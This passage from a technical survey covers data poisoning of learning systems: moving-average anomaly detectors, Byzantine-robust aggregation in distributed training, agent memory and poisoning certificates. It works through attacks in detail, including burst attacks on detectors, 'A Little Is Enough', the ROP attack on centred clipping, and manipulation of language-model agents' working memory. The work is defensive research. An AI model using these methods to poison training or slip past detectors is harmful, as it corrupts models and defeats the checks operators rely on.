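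*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gives the same bound and also considers a detector that retrains only occasionally. The acceptable range stays fixed between retrainings, so each retraining after the first moves s by less than one radius, however many hostile inputs arrive. An attacker who waits through more retrainings therefore needs fewer inputs. In a simplified version with no honest data, the minimum number of hostile inputs needed to move s by three radii is 27 over four retrainings and 10 over ten.

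Most detectors can't keep all their data, because what counts as normal changes over time. The simplest way to forget is to hold n constant in the update:

s ← s + (x − s)/n

Old data no longer makes the average harder to move. Every hostile input moves it by 1/n radii, so after i hostile inputs it has moved D = i/n radii. When n is 1,000, moving it three radii takes only 3,000 hostile inputs. This detector limits each step to 1/n radii but sets no limit on the total distance.

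This update slightly reduces the weight of every old input. A detector could instead store the last n inputs and drop one whenever a new one arrives. If it drops one at random, D is still i/n on average. Dropping the oldest is worse by direct calculation, although Kloft and Laskov treat it as much the same. At first, the hostile inputs replace honest ones that lie behind the moving average, so the average moves by more than 1/n each time. In the long run it moves about twice as fast as with random removal, and moving it three radii takes roughly 1,700 hostile inputs.

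Kloft and Laskov simulated dropping the stored input nearest to the new one, with a window of 100 inputs, and found that displacement still grew linearly. This rule looks safer because an attacker who sends many similar inputs would mostly replace their own, but the attack became faster as the vectors got longer. For long vectors, it was faster than against the simple update.

So far no honest input has arrived during the attack. Now suppose that each input is hostile with probability ε, independently of the others, and that the honest inputs still average out at the starting point. A hostile input moves s forward by 1/n radii. An honest one moves it back by D/n on average, because it lies D radii behind. The expected change per input is therefore

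[ε − (1−ε)D] / n

The push from hostile inputs is constant, but the pull from honest ones grows with distance. They balance at D = ε/(1−ε), and starting from zero, the expected displacement after i inputs of both kinds is

E(D) = ε/(1−ε) × [1 − (1 − (1−ε)/n)^i]

The bracketed term never exceeds 1, so the expected displacement never exceeds ε/(1−ε) radii, however long the attack lasts. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can expect to move the average by at most 0.053 radii, and one with 20% by at most 0.25 radii.

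| What the detector keeps | Displacement | To move 3 radii with n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All data, only hostile inputs arriving | at most ln(1 + i/n) | at least 19,086 hostile inputs |
| A fixed window, only hostile inputs arriving | i/n | 3,000 hostile inputs |
| A fixed window, attacker's share ε | expected value at most ε/(1−ε) | a share of at least 75% |

The window size n affects how quickly the average approaches this ceiling but not the ceiling itself. If all data were kept, the average would approach the same ceiling much more slowly. The protection comes from the honest inputs, and the window alone provides none.

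### When the detector rejects honest input

The ceiling depends on the detector accepting every honest input even after the average has moved, an assumption that Kloft and Laskov call artificial. In the example of three radii, honest inputs lie within one radius of the starting point, so the detector rejects all of them once the average is more than two radii from that point. Honest inputs then no longer pull the average back, and it keeps moving as fast as the attacker's inputs can push it.

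The bound can fail much earlier. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, half the honest ones lie 0.8 radii below the starting point and half lie 0.8 radii above it, and the attacker pushes upwards with 20% of the traffic. The formula gives a maximum displacement of 0.25 radii. But once the average has risen by 0.2 radii, the lower group falls outside the acceptable range, and the remaining honest inputs help to pull the average upwards until it passes them. It settles at 1.3 radii, about five times the formula's maximum, where the upper group's downward pull balances the attacker's push. If the attacker controls more than a third of the traffic, the average moves out of the upper group's range as well, and displacement grows without limit.

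Kloft and Laskov propose monitoring the false-alarm rate, the share of honest inputs that the detector rejects. If it exceeds a limit α, the detector returns to a saved safe state. In the example above, half of all honest inputs would suddenly trigger alarms at a displacement of 0.2, so a limit of 1% or even 10% would stop the attack there.

This changes the ceiling only slightly. While the false-alarm rate is at most α, at least 1−α of the honest inputs still pull the average back. The rejected ones would mostly have pulled hardest, and losing them shifts the average of the rest by at most α radii towards the attacker. The expected change per input is therefore at most

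[ε + (1−ε)(α − (1−α)D)] / n

which is zero at

D = [ε + α(1−ε)] / [(1−ε)(1−α)]

With ε = 5% and α = 0.5%, the ceiling rises from 0.053 to 0.058 radii. The proof also assumes that honest inputs are spread symmetrically along the direction of the attack, so that a reset alone doesn't move the average towards the attacker.

Measuring α is the harder part in practice, because a rejection does not show whether the input was honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new data back, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, and only then training the detector on it. The operator still needs some inputs known to be honest and a safe state that really is safe. An attacker might also trigger resets on purpose to erase what the detector has recently learned.

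### Clipping instead of rejecting

A different update avoids shutting out honest input. It shrinks distant inputs rather than discarding them:

s ← s + η · clip(x − s, c)

Here η is the learning rate, which replaces 1/n, and clip(x − s, c) is the difference between input and state, shortened to length c if it is longer. Researchers apply the same operation to model parameter updates in distributed training.

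To find the ceiling, suppose that all honest inputs equal μ and let d be the distance of s from μ in the attacker's direction. A hostile input moves s by at most ηc, whether it lies just beyond the threshold or a million units away. As long as d is at most c, an honest input pulls s back by ηd. The expected change per input is

η[εc − (1−ε)d]

so the state settles at

d = εc / (1−ε)

This is at most c when ε is one half or less, so the calculation is consistent. If d is greater than c, clipping also limits the honest pull to ηc, and the expected change becomes ηc(2ε − 1). This is negative when ε is below one half, so the state comes back from any distance. When ε is above one half, the expected change is positive and constant, so the state moves away without limit. At exactly one half, the expected change is zero for any state already beyond c.

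For delivery times with c = 2 days, an attacker with 20% of the reports can move the average by half a day, and one with 40% can move it by 1.33 days. With 60% and η = 0.01, the average moves nearly five days in the first 1,000 reports and then keeps moving by 0.004 days per report.

The learning rate does not appear in the ceiling and changes only the speed at which the expected state approaches it. With ε = 20%, the state covers 95% of the distance in about 375 reports when η is 0.01 and in about 3,750 when η is 0.001. An operator who lowers η gains time to notice the attack but does not reduce its eventual effect. (A lower η does make the state fluctuate less around its expected value, which matters below.)

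When honest inputs differ from one another, shrinking c lowers the ceiling only so far, although the formula suggests an operator could make it as small as they like. If the honest inputs are spread much more widely than c, almost all of them get clipped too, and each pulls the state by the full c, some up and some down. The state then settles where the honest inputs below it outnumber those above it by enough to cancel the attacker's push. This is as far as the same attacker could move the median in the first section. For normally distributed honest data with ε = 25% and c at a tenth of a standard deviation, the formula gives 0.03 standard deviations, but the state moves by about 0.43.

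This matches an older result in statistics about the Huber estimator, which picks the value that minimises a penalty on its distance from each data point. The penalty grows with the square of the distance up to a threshold and linearly beyond it. As *LARP* (2025), a paper on filtering data before training, explains, the estimator becomes the median as the threshold shrinks to zero and the mean as it grows without limit. According to *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026), repeated clipped steps move gradually towards this estimator. If the number of steps is limited, a tiny threshold leaves the state where it started. A detector that runs for years has no such limit, so a tiny threshold mostly delays an attacker.

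Clipped updates are also useful without an attacker, when honest data contains rare extreme values. But a guarantee for that case does not necessarily cover hostile input. *Heavy-tailed Streaming Statistical Estimation* (2021) proves results for clipped updates on data with rare extreme values, but leaves for future work the case where a constant fraction of the data consists of arbitrary outliers.

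### Tests on real web requests

Kloft and Laskov (2012) tested the accept-or-reject detector on real web traffic. They recorded 145,069 requests over ten days at a Fraunhofer research institute and drew 2,950 of them at random as normal data. For malicious data, they used 69 attack instances from 20 exploits, which are inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. They described each request by the three-byte sequences it contained.

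Kloft and Laskov first gave the attacker full control over the incoming data, with a window of 250 requests and the rule that drops the nearest stored input. Displacement grew linearly, at about half the rate of i/n. They attribute the slower growth to approximations in turning ideal attack vectors into real requests. Even so, the attacker needed to replace only 2% to 35% of the stored requests, depending on the exploit.

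They then calculated the share of traffic that an attacker would need if honest requests kept arriving. They averaged 1,000 normal requests and set the radius so that the detector rejected 0.1% of normal traffic. The 20 exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the boundary. Solving D = ε/(1−ε) for ε gives a critical share of

ε = D / (1 + D)

which ranges from 5.5% to 15.2%. (The paper's text rounds this generously to between 5% and 20%.) For 15 of the 20 exploits, the critical share is between 13% and 15.2%. On a busy site, sending that much traffic could be expensive, but on a quiet one it might take only a few requests an hour.

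Kloft and Laskov checked the two extreme cases by simulation, using the simple update with constant n.

| Exploit | Distance outside the boundary | Predicted critical share | Attack failed at | Attack succeeded at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT-N WebAdmin overflow | 0.058 radii | 5.5% | 4.5% | 6% |
| IIS 5.0 WebDAV | 0.179 radii | 15.2% | 14% | 16% |

The formula predicts the turning point well. The simulations ran for ten times the window size, long enough for the expected displacement to come within 0.1% of its final value, so the failed attacks probably would not have succeeded by running longer. The displacements were also small enough that few honest requests fell outside the boundary. In a separate test, Kloft and Laskov measured how much attacks with various shares of the traffic raised the false-alarm rate. They concluded that a limit of 0.5% would be practical because it would not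 keep interrupting normal operation.

However, these simulations do not test two of the theorem's assumptions. They drew the normal requests in random order from a fixed pool, so their average did not change over time, and mixed in the attacker's requests at a constant rate. Real traffic changes between day and night, and a real attacker chooses when to send.

### Bursts and fluctuations

An attacker who controls a tiny share of the overall traffic can still push the average past the ceiling by sending hostile inputs in a burst. Suppose 500 hostile inputs arrive in a row at a detector with n = 1,000. Each moves the average by 1/1,000 of a radius, so the burst moves it by half a radius. If the detector receives a million inputs that year, the attacker's long-run share is 0.05%, and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.0005 radii, which is 1,000 times less than the burst moved the average.

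The formula is correct under its assumptions, but one of them is that inputs arrive independently of one another, and the hostile inputs in the burst do not.

Honest inputs later undo the displacement. With the simple update, about 690 of them halve it. With a window that drops the oldest input, the burst moves the average further, by 0.65 radii, and honest inputs start to undo this only once the hostile ones become the oldest in the window. In both cases, the recovery may not matter to the attacker, because the malicious request has to get through only once.

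The most distant exploit in the web detector's data was 0.179 radii outside the boundary, so with n = 1,000, a burst of about 180 ideal hostile requests would be enough to make the detector accept it. That is 0.12% of the 145,069 requests recorded in ten days, compared with the 15.2% that the formula requires. Real requests might be only half as effective as ideal ones, as in the first experiment, but the attacker would then need only about 360, or 0.25% of the recorded requests.

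An operator can restore a ceiling by limiting the attacker's share within every window and not just over the long run. Suppose at most εn of any n consecutive inputs are hostile, and honest inputs all equal the starting value and always get accepted. The attacker's best plan is to send the whole allowance in one burst, wait until the next allowance is available, and repeat. The displacement right after a burst then approaches

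ε / (1 − e^−(1−ε))

For ε = 20%, this is 0.36 radii, compared with 0.25 for evenly spread input. This version limits the maximum displacement, not just its expected value. But the operator has to enforce the share, which is difficult if the attacker can open many accounts.

Holding data back for a day, which Kloft and Laskov suggest for a different reason, could also help if the detector shuffles the batch before learning from it. A burst of 180 requests would be mixed with roughly 14,500 others and make up 1.2% of the batch. To get the same effect as before, the attacker would have to send about 2,600 requests that day, or 15.2% of the total.

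Even without bursts, ε/(1−ε) limits only the average displacement over many possible runs, and an attacker can wait for a lucky moment in a single run. Kloft and Laskov also bound the variance. With ε = 5% and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is at most 0.024 radii, and the expected displacement is at most 0.053. The actual standard deviation is probably smaller, since the bound covers the most widely spread honest data possible. With n = 100,000, the limit on the standard deviation falls to 0.0024. The window size therefore matters against a patient attacker, who can wait until the displacement exceeds its expected value.

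### Adapting to real change

A longer window reduces both bursts and fluctuations, but it also makes the detector respond more slowly to real change. Barreno and colleagues describe this as a general tension, because a system that learns more from its data also gives an attacker more influence over what it learns.

Suppose the normal value changes permanently, but by little enough that the detector still accepts the new inputs. With n = 1,000, the average covers 90% of the change after about 2,300 inputs. A detector that weights every past input equally is very hard to attack with a burst, but if it has already seen a million inputs, it needs another nine million to adjust by the same amount.

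The two costs can be compared directly. A burst of k hostile inputs moves the average by k/n radii. If the honest value drifts steadily by v radii per input, the average trails behind it by about nv radii. The sum of the two is smallest at

n = √(k/v)

For a burst of 100 inputs and a drift of one radius per 10,000 inputs, the best window is 1,000, and the burst and the drift each contribute 0.1 radii of error. With a window of 10,000, the burst would move the average by 0.01 radii, but the average would trail a full radius behind the honest value, and the detector would start to reject a large share of honest inputs.

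Drift also weakens the ceiling. The proof measures displacement from a fixed honest average, so it doesn't bound how far the detector may be from normal behaviour once that behaviour has changed. A slow attack and a slow honest change can look identical from the inputs alone. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports problems with both fixed thresholds and continual updating in a monitor for groups of accounts that copy a company's AI model. Thresholds set once on early data later gave false alarms in 12% of weeks instead of the intended 1%. Slowly growing campaigns sharply reduced the detection rate of monitors that kept updating.

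A detector that rejects distant inputs can also fail to adapt to a sudden legitimate change. If a website changes its software and every normal request now lies more than r from the old average, the detector rejects all of them and never learns the new pattern. The false-alarm limit makes this worse because it returns the detector to a safe state that is now out of date. Someone has to approve a new safe state by hand.

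The clipped update copes better with a sudden change. It moves up to ηc towards the new value per input, however far away that value is, and eventually reaches it as long as honest inputs are in the majority. But it would follow a hostile majority in the same way.

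## Training on updates from many contributors, some hostile

In distributed training, a server improves a model using updates from many contributors, each with data of its own. Phones can jointly train a keyboard's word prediction this way, and hospitals a model that reads scans, without handing over the messages or images. The stored state is the model's parameters, a vector that may have millions of entries. A training round has three steps:

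- The server sends the current parameters to the contributors.
- Each contributor works out, on a random batch of its own data, how the parameters should change to reduce the model's errors, and sends back a vector. Up to its sign, this vector is a gradient, and on average it shrinks to zero where no small change would help any more.
- The server combines the vectors into one and moves the parameters a small step in that direction.

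If the server takes a plain average of the vectors it receives, a single hostile contributor who can send any vector can set the average to any value. For example, if nine honest contributors send 1 and the tenth wants the average to be −5, it sends −59. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that every fixed weighted sum has the same weakness. Researchers therefore look for Byzantine-robust aggregation, which means combining the vectors in a way that limits the influence of a minority sending arbitrary values.

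### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

One idea is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues point out that two hostile contributors can defeat this together. One sends a huge vector, which moves the average far from the honest updates, and the other sends that average, which always has the smallest total.

Their own rule, Krum, ignores distant reports. It assumes that at most t of the n contributors are hostile and works as follows:

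- For each report, find the n − t − 2 other reports closest to it.
- Add up the squared distances to those reports.
- Use the report with the smallest sum and discard the rest.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean apply the rules from the first section to each parameter separately. The trimmed mean here drops the t highest and t lowest values.

Suppose five honest contributors report 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 for a single parameter, averaging 1.06, and two hostile contributors join them. The table shows the combined update with t = 2.

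| Rule | Hostile reports are 10 and 10 | Hostile reports are 1.3 and 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.61 | 1.13 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Median | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.2 | 1.17 |

All three robust rules withstand the large lie. With the modest lie, the plain average comes closest to the honest value, and Krum selects a hostile report because the two identical hostile reports count as each other's neighbours.

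Within a round, Krum guarantees that its output points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient, provided that 2t + 2 < n, where t of the n contributors are hostile, and the honest reports are accurate enough. With 25 contributors, five of them hostile, the noise in the honest reports must be below about 9% of the gradient's length. The gradient shrinks as the model improves and the noise usually doesn't, so this guarantee eventually lapses during training.

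For each parameter, the median keeps its usual guarantee of staying within the honest range, and so does the trimmed mean if at most t contributors are hostile. But small errors in many parameters can add up to a large one. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if only the overall spread of honest reports is bounded, the error of both rules can be √d times that of the best methods, where d is the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that is a factor of 1,000.

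Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules over a whole training run. With n contributors who hold N data points each, the trimmed mean's final error is of the order

ε/√N + 1/√(Nn)

for bowl-shaped problems, and no method can do better apart from logarithmic factors. With 100 contributors, 10,000 data points each and ε = 10%, both terms are 0.001. Recruiting more contributors shrinks only the second term.

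This bound covers the whole run, but the algorithm has each contributor use all its data in every round, so honest reports barely differ. Training usually uses small random batches, which make honest reports much noisier and an attacker's reports harder to detect.

### Small pushes that add up

Suppose 10 of 100 contributors are hostile and the server clips every report to size 1 before averaging. Those 10 can shift the average by up to 0.1 per round. With a step size of 1, they can move the parameters by up to 100 over 1,000 rounds if nothing corrects the drift.

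Honest reports pull the parameters back, as they did with the running average. If the pull is μ times the displacement, it balances the attacker's push at a displacement of about 0.11/μ. For μ = 1 the attacker gets no further than 0.11, but for μ = 0.001 the balance point is at 111, further than the attacker could travel in 1,000 rounds.

*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) showed that robust rules are vulnerable to this kind of attack. In one example, called "A Little Is Enough", each hostile contributor sends the honest average plus a small shift, measured in standard deviations of the honest reports. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) gives the formula for the size of the shift. With five hostile contributors among 25, the shift is about 0.25 standard deviations per parameter. If the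 honest values are normally distributed, about 80% of them are further from the average than that, so a filter for outliers would remove honest reports first.

The attack depends on pushing in the same direction every round. When Özfatura and colleagues reversed the push in alternate rounds, training with the trimmed mean converged normally.

Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that a large class of rules cannot escape the problem. It includes every method that gives the same result if the reports within a round swap senders, and so covers Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. On some bowl-shaped problem with steepness μ and honest noise of variance σ², any such method leaves the model's error above its minimum by an amount of the order

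εσ²/μ

The proof needs enough contributors for the length of the run, including at least 32 hostile ones for 1,000 rounds. They write that such rules eventually diverge, but for a fixed μ the theorem proves only that some error always remains. The error becomes unbounded only as μ approaches zero and the bowl flattens.

The argument compares two situations that look the same to the server. In both, 1,000 contributors train a single parameter x. In the first, all of them are honest but noisy. Each sends −x with probability 99% and 10 − x with probability 1%, so the reports average 0.1 − x and the right answer is x = 0.1.

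In the second situation, 60 contributors are hostile. The honest ones always send −x, so the right answer is 0, but about ten of the hostile ones send 10 − x in each round, with the number varying as it would by chance. The server receives the same mix of reports as in the first situation, so whatever value it settles on is off by at least 0.05 in one of the two.

The two situations differ in who sends the unusual reports. In the first, every contributor sends about ten over 1,000 rounds. In the second, each of the 60 hostile contributors sends about 167 over the same period and the others send none. A server that keeps a record of each contributor can tell the situations apart.

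That record is useful only if the hostile contributors stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the lower bound applies to every method if a different group can be hostile in each round. They suggest registering all participants in advance, because an attacker who keeps opening new accounts gets the same benefit.

### Centred clipping and momentum

Their proposed defence has two parts. The first, centred clipping, starts from a vector v, normally the previous round's combined update, and computes

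v ← v + (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖xᵢ − v‖)

where xᵢ is the report of contributor i, ‖xᵢ − v‖ is its distance from v, and τ is the radius beyond which the server clips a report. No contributor can therefore move v by more than τ/n. For the seven reports in the table, with v = 1 and τ = 0.5, the result is 1.19 when the hostile reports are 10 and 1.13 when they are 1.3.

The clipped running average in the previous section works much the same way, but here each contributor counts once per round, so contributors gain nothing by sending updates more often.

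Karimireddy and colleagues prove a bound for centred clipping when ε is at most 10%. Let ρ² be the expected squared distance between two honest reports. After enough repetitions of the step, the expected squared error is at most about 4,000ερ². At ε = 10%, the bound allows an error of about 20ρ, while a randomly chosen honest report typically lies within about ρ of the honest average. They did not try to tighten the constant. The bound is more useful for showing that the worst-case error shrinks as honest reports become more alike.

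The second part, contributor momentum, makes those differences smaller. Each contributor sends a running average m of its updates g instead of the latest one:

m ← βm + (1 − β)g

Averaging multiplies the variance of independent noise by (1 − β)/(1 + β) in the long run. At β = 0.9 that is 0.1/1.9, or about 5%, so the standard deviation falls to 23% of its original value. A push that always goes the same way keeps its full size, because the weights in the average add up to 1. The earlier push of 0.25 standard deviations is now 1.1 standard deviations of the averaged reports. To stay equally well hidden, the attacker has to make it more than four times smaller, or 14 times smaller at β = 0.99.

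Momentum also gets around the lower bound, because each report now reflects its sender's past. For contributors whose data come from the same distribution, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient over T rounds is of the order

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + ε) )

This goes to zero as training continues, provided longer runs use smaller steps and a β closer to 1. With 100 contributors and ε = 10%, the term in brackets is 0.11, compared with 0.01 without an attacker, so reaching a given accuracy takes about 11 times as many rounds, ignoring constants.

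A small gradient means no small change would improve the model on honest data. A neural network has many such points, and the theorem doesn't determine which of them training reaches. An attacker might therefore still influence where the parameters end up, and the theorem doesn't limit how far the attacker can move them. Karimireddy and colleagues treat hidden backdoors as a separate problem. A model with a hidden backdoor works normally except on inputs the attacker chooses.

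In their experiments, 25 contributors trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Five contributors were hostile in three of the four attacks, and 11 were hostile in the other. Momentum generally improved every rule, and centred clipping did best in almost all tests. Özfatura and colleagues later ran a similar test of centred clipping against the "A Little Is Enough" attack. The classifier's accuracy was 37% without momentum, 80% at β = 0.9 and 85% at β = 0.99.

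### An attack on the reference point

Centred clipping measures every report against the previous combined update. Contributors can work out that update because they see the parameters before and after each round and can divide the change by the step size. Özfatura and colleagues used this to build an attack called relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP).

Earlier attacks place their push near the current honest average. If that average is some distance from the reference point, clipping shrinks the push as well. ROP places its push next to the reference point, where it can use the whole clipping radius. Clipping limits only a report's distance from the reference point, not its direction, so ROP pushes at right angles to the reference direction. Each successful push also becomes part of the next reference point.

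Momentum helps this attacker by making the reference point change slowly, so pushes at right angles to it keep nearly the same direction and add up. A filter based on angles would probably make matters worse, because in one measurement with β = 0.9, the hostile reports had an average cosine similarity to the reference point of 0.44 and the honest ones 0.07, where 1 means the same direction.

The table gives the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with centred clipping, τ = 1 and β = 0.99. Guessing would get 10%.

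| Hostile contributors out of 25 | "A Little Is Enough", similar data | ROP, similar data | ROP, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 85% | 75% |
| 2 | 87% | 80% | 51% |
| 3 | 86% | 66% | 37% |
| 7 | 80% | 46% | 23% |

With five hostile contributors and similar data, ROP reduced accuracy to 49%. This does not contradict the theorem for centred clipping, which applies only up to ε = 10%. Two hostile contributors make up 8%, which is within that range, and with similar data their attack lowered accuracy by only about 7 percentage points. The last column is more worrying, since contributors' data usually differ in practice.

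To repair the weakness, Özfatura and colleagues propose preventing attackers from predicting which reference point the server will apply to their reports. The server clusters contributors by how similar their reports are to the current reference point, then forms small groups by drawing one contributor at random from each cluster. It clips the groups' averages one after another, moving the reference point each time. With β = 0.9, accuracy came close to the attack-free level under all the attacks they tried.

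They also acknowledge that hostile contributors in several clusters can land in the same group and partly cooperate again. The evidence for the repair comes from experiments, and an attack designed for the new rule might do better than ROP did.

### Guarantees in 2025 and 2026

Recent theory describes a rule's quality by a single number κ. It is the worst possible squared error of the combined update, divided by the variance of the honest reports. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, show that no rule can have a κ below

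ε/(1 − 2ε)

which is 0.33 at ε = 20% and 2 at ε = 40%. With five hostile contributors among 25, their bounds put Krum's κ between 1.5 and 7.8. MultiKrum, which averages several of the reports with the smallest sums, lies between 1.3 and 4.4 if it averages 20. Practitioners had preferred it for years, but this was the first proof that it is robust at all.

How κ affects training depends on why honest reports differ. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, separate random noise from lasting differences between contributors' data. They prove that momentum removes the error due to noise as training continues. The differences in data leave a squared gradient of the order

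κG² / (1 − κB²)

where G measures how far honest contributors disagree even at the best common parameters, and B how much their disagreement grows away from them. At ε = 20%, the best possible κ is about 1/3. The floor is then G²/3 if B is zero and three times as large if B² = 2, and at B² = 3 the guarantee disappears.

Averaging over time does not help here, because a hospital with unusually old patients sends updates that differ from the others' in every round, so its running average differs too. Bolatov and colleagues find a similar floor for their method with steps of fixed length, and *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) finds one for a robust version of the neural-network training algorithm Muon. In Ruan and colleagues' experiments with four hostile contributors out of 17, every rule they tried left a gap to attack-free training. When the contributors' data differed greatly, a gap appeared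 even when nobody was hostile.

The proof that the floor is unavoidable uses a rule constructed to err in the same direction every round, by as much as its κ permits. Another rule could do better, but the paper cites an earlier result that no deterministic method can remove the error entirely.

*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested several aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with data that differed greatly between contributors. Krum averaged only 26–28% accuracy across the attacks, less than the coordinate-wise median. The paper's own defence stores the combined updates of past rounds and checks new updates against the main directions in that history. The history is persistent state, and one of the tested attacks shifts it gradually until hostile directions look normal. The defence was competitive against this attack, but it had no consistent advantage when contributors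 mislabelled their training data, because those updates resembled honest ones.

Guarantees also weaken when only some contributors take part in each round, because a small group can have a hostile majority by chance, like the panels of voters in the first section. If 20 of 100 contributors are hostile and the server picks five at random, hostile contributors form a majority in about 53 rounds in 1,000. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) tests an attack that waits for such a round and then sends a vector pointing back to the starting parameters. Every robust rule in the test stayed stuck near the start without clipping, but when clipping was added, a round with a hostile majority did only limited damage and training reached the solution.

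### What carries over to an agent's memory

These methods suit an agent that collects the same kind of measurement from many known sources. If 50 registered customers each report delivery times every week, the agent can keep a running average for each customer and combine the averages by centred clipping. A customer who exaggerates a little every week would gradually stand out.

Most memory entries arrive one at a time, not in rounds. An agent may read one web page on a subject and store a sentence from it, with no other reports to compare it with. Krum needs at least five reports to withstand a single hostile one. The sources also need lasting identities, but anyone can put up five new websites.

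The larger problem is that an honest source may disagree with the others because it has information they lack. If nine shops describe a heater as safe and the tenth reports a recall issued that morning, Krum and the median discard the recall report. Clipping keeps it but reduces its weight, which makes little sense for a claim that is either true or false.

Karimireddy and colleagues produced a similar failure without any attacker. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with 16 contributors on data in which half the images showed one digit, a quarter showed a second, and the other digits were increasingly rare. With Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median, the classifier learned only the two common digits and reached at most 75% accuracy. Centred clipping and the trimmed mean, which use more of the unusual reports, did not have this problem.

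Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, studied a team of language-model agents in which the evidence for each answer is spread over several specialists. Each specialist passes its internal working memory to a coordinator, which writes the answer. When they removed one essential specialist from each of 21 questions the team had answered correctly, ten of the answers became wrong. A rule that excludes the specialist who differs most from the others could do the same damage whenever that specialist holds essential evidence.

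They also trained a filter to recognise manipulated working memory. Against an attacker who knew about it, the filter did no better than discarding the same number of specialists at random.

Keeping a record of each source works against steady attackers in training, but it runs into the same difficulty here. A safety regulator that regularly contradicts manufacturers and a competitor that regularly invents faults both differ from the majority in the same direction, so their records alone do not show which of them is honest.

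## Certificates against an attacker who watches and adapts

When an agent learns from one message at a time, an attacker may be able to see how each message changed the agent before writing the next. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) give what they believe is the first general method for computing certificates against such an attacker. A certificate is a proven bound on the worst result that any attack in a stated class can achieve, including attacks nobody has tried yet.

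### Data poisoned once

Most earlier certificates assume that the attacker changes part of a training set before training starts. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) computed such certificates for a language model that calls software tools. They split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts, trained a copy of a small model on each part and let the copies vote. A hostile example can corrupt only the copy trained on its part, so it changes at most one vote. If the leading answer is at least 2k + 1 votes ahead, k hostile examples cannot change it. For the median test request, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to get a different tool call. With this method, one answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics card instead of 0.3.

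Other methods certify ordinary training without a vote. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) computes a region that contains every set of parameters training could produce, given what the attacker may change.

These are budgeted bounds, and one hostile example a day would use up a budget of 249 in about eight months.

Watching the agent also helps an attacker choose the right moment. In the earlier example, the agent pays suppliers whose trust score is above 0.70. Honest reviews move a supplier's score up and down, and on one day in ten a single fake review would lift it over the threshold. An attacker who has to choose the day in advance succeeds 10% of the time, while one who can see the score can wait for a day when the fake review will work.

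Some static certificates cover an attacker who watches. If training is deterministic and the certificate covers every dataset with up to k changed items, it holds however the attacker chooses those changes. But this assumes that the attack does not alter the honest data. When people rate a model's answers, an attack that shifts the model changes the answers they see, and so changes their honest ratings. The certificate also applies to one particular dataset, so an operator cannot compute it before the honest data has arrived.

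### The attack as a decision problem

Bose and colleagues write the learner as a rule F that turns the current parameters θ and a new input z into the next parameters:

θ′ = F(θ, z)

The input comes from the attacker with probability ε and otherwise from a fixed distribution of honest data. The attacker knows θ and everything that happened before, and can send anything within an allowed set, such as all vectors up to a certain length.

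The learner's next parameters depend only on its current parameters and the new input, so the attacker faces a Markov decision process, the standard model for a series of choices with uncertain results. The parameters θ are the state, the hostile input is the action, and the attacker tries to maximize the loss ℓ(θ), averaged over an endless run. The best action depends only on the current state, so the attacker gains nothing by remembering how the learner reached it.

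Finding the best attack is usually impossible because θ can take infinitely many values. Bose and colleagues bound its effect instead. Pick any function λ that gives each state a number. Their Theorem 1 states that the long-run average loss is at most

max over θ and z of [ ℓ(θ) + E(λ(θ′)) − λ(θ) ]

where E(λ(θ′)) is the expected value of λ after the next input.

The proof relies on λ having the same average before and after a step in the long run. Adding λ's expected change to the loss therefore leaves the average loss unchanged, and that average can't be larger than the maximum of the sum over all states. So checking a single step from every possible state is enough to bound an attack of any length.

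Every λ gives a valid bound, but most are useless. With λ = 0, the bound is the highest loss of any state. A good λ falls on average wherever the loss is high, and this drop offsets the loss. Under a technical condition, the best λ gives the exact worst case.

### A pull towards a fixed point

The method is easiest to follow for an average with regularisation, which here means a pull towards zero at every step:

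θ ← (1 − η − ησ)θ + ηz

The learning rate η sets how much each input counts, and σ sets the strength of the pull. Suppose honest inputs average 0, hostile ones lie between −R and R, and the attacker wants θ to be as high as possible, so ℓ(θ) = θ. Choose

λ(θ) = θ / (η(1 + σ))

The expected next state is (1 − η(1 + σ))θ + ηεz, so λ changes by −θ + εz/(1 + σ) on average. Adding the loss θ cancels the first term. What remains is largest when z = R, and the bound is

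εR / (1 + σ)

An attacker who always sends R achieves exactly this, so the bound cannot be improved. If honest inputs average μ instead of 0, the formula still gives the largest shift from the attack-free estimate, with R measured from μ. (The ceiling of ε/(1−ε) radii for the running average was slightly higher because hostile inputs there could move along with the average.)

With ε = 5% and R = 10, the attacker can shift the long-run mean by 0.5 without regularisation and by 0.25 with σ = 1. But σ = 1 also halves the honest estimate. If suppliers take 20 days to deliver, the agent will estimate 10, a far larger error than the attacker could cause.

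If the attacker pushes in the same direction as the pull, the total error is

(σ|μ| + εR) / (1 + σ)

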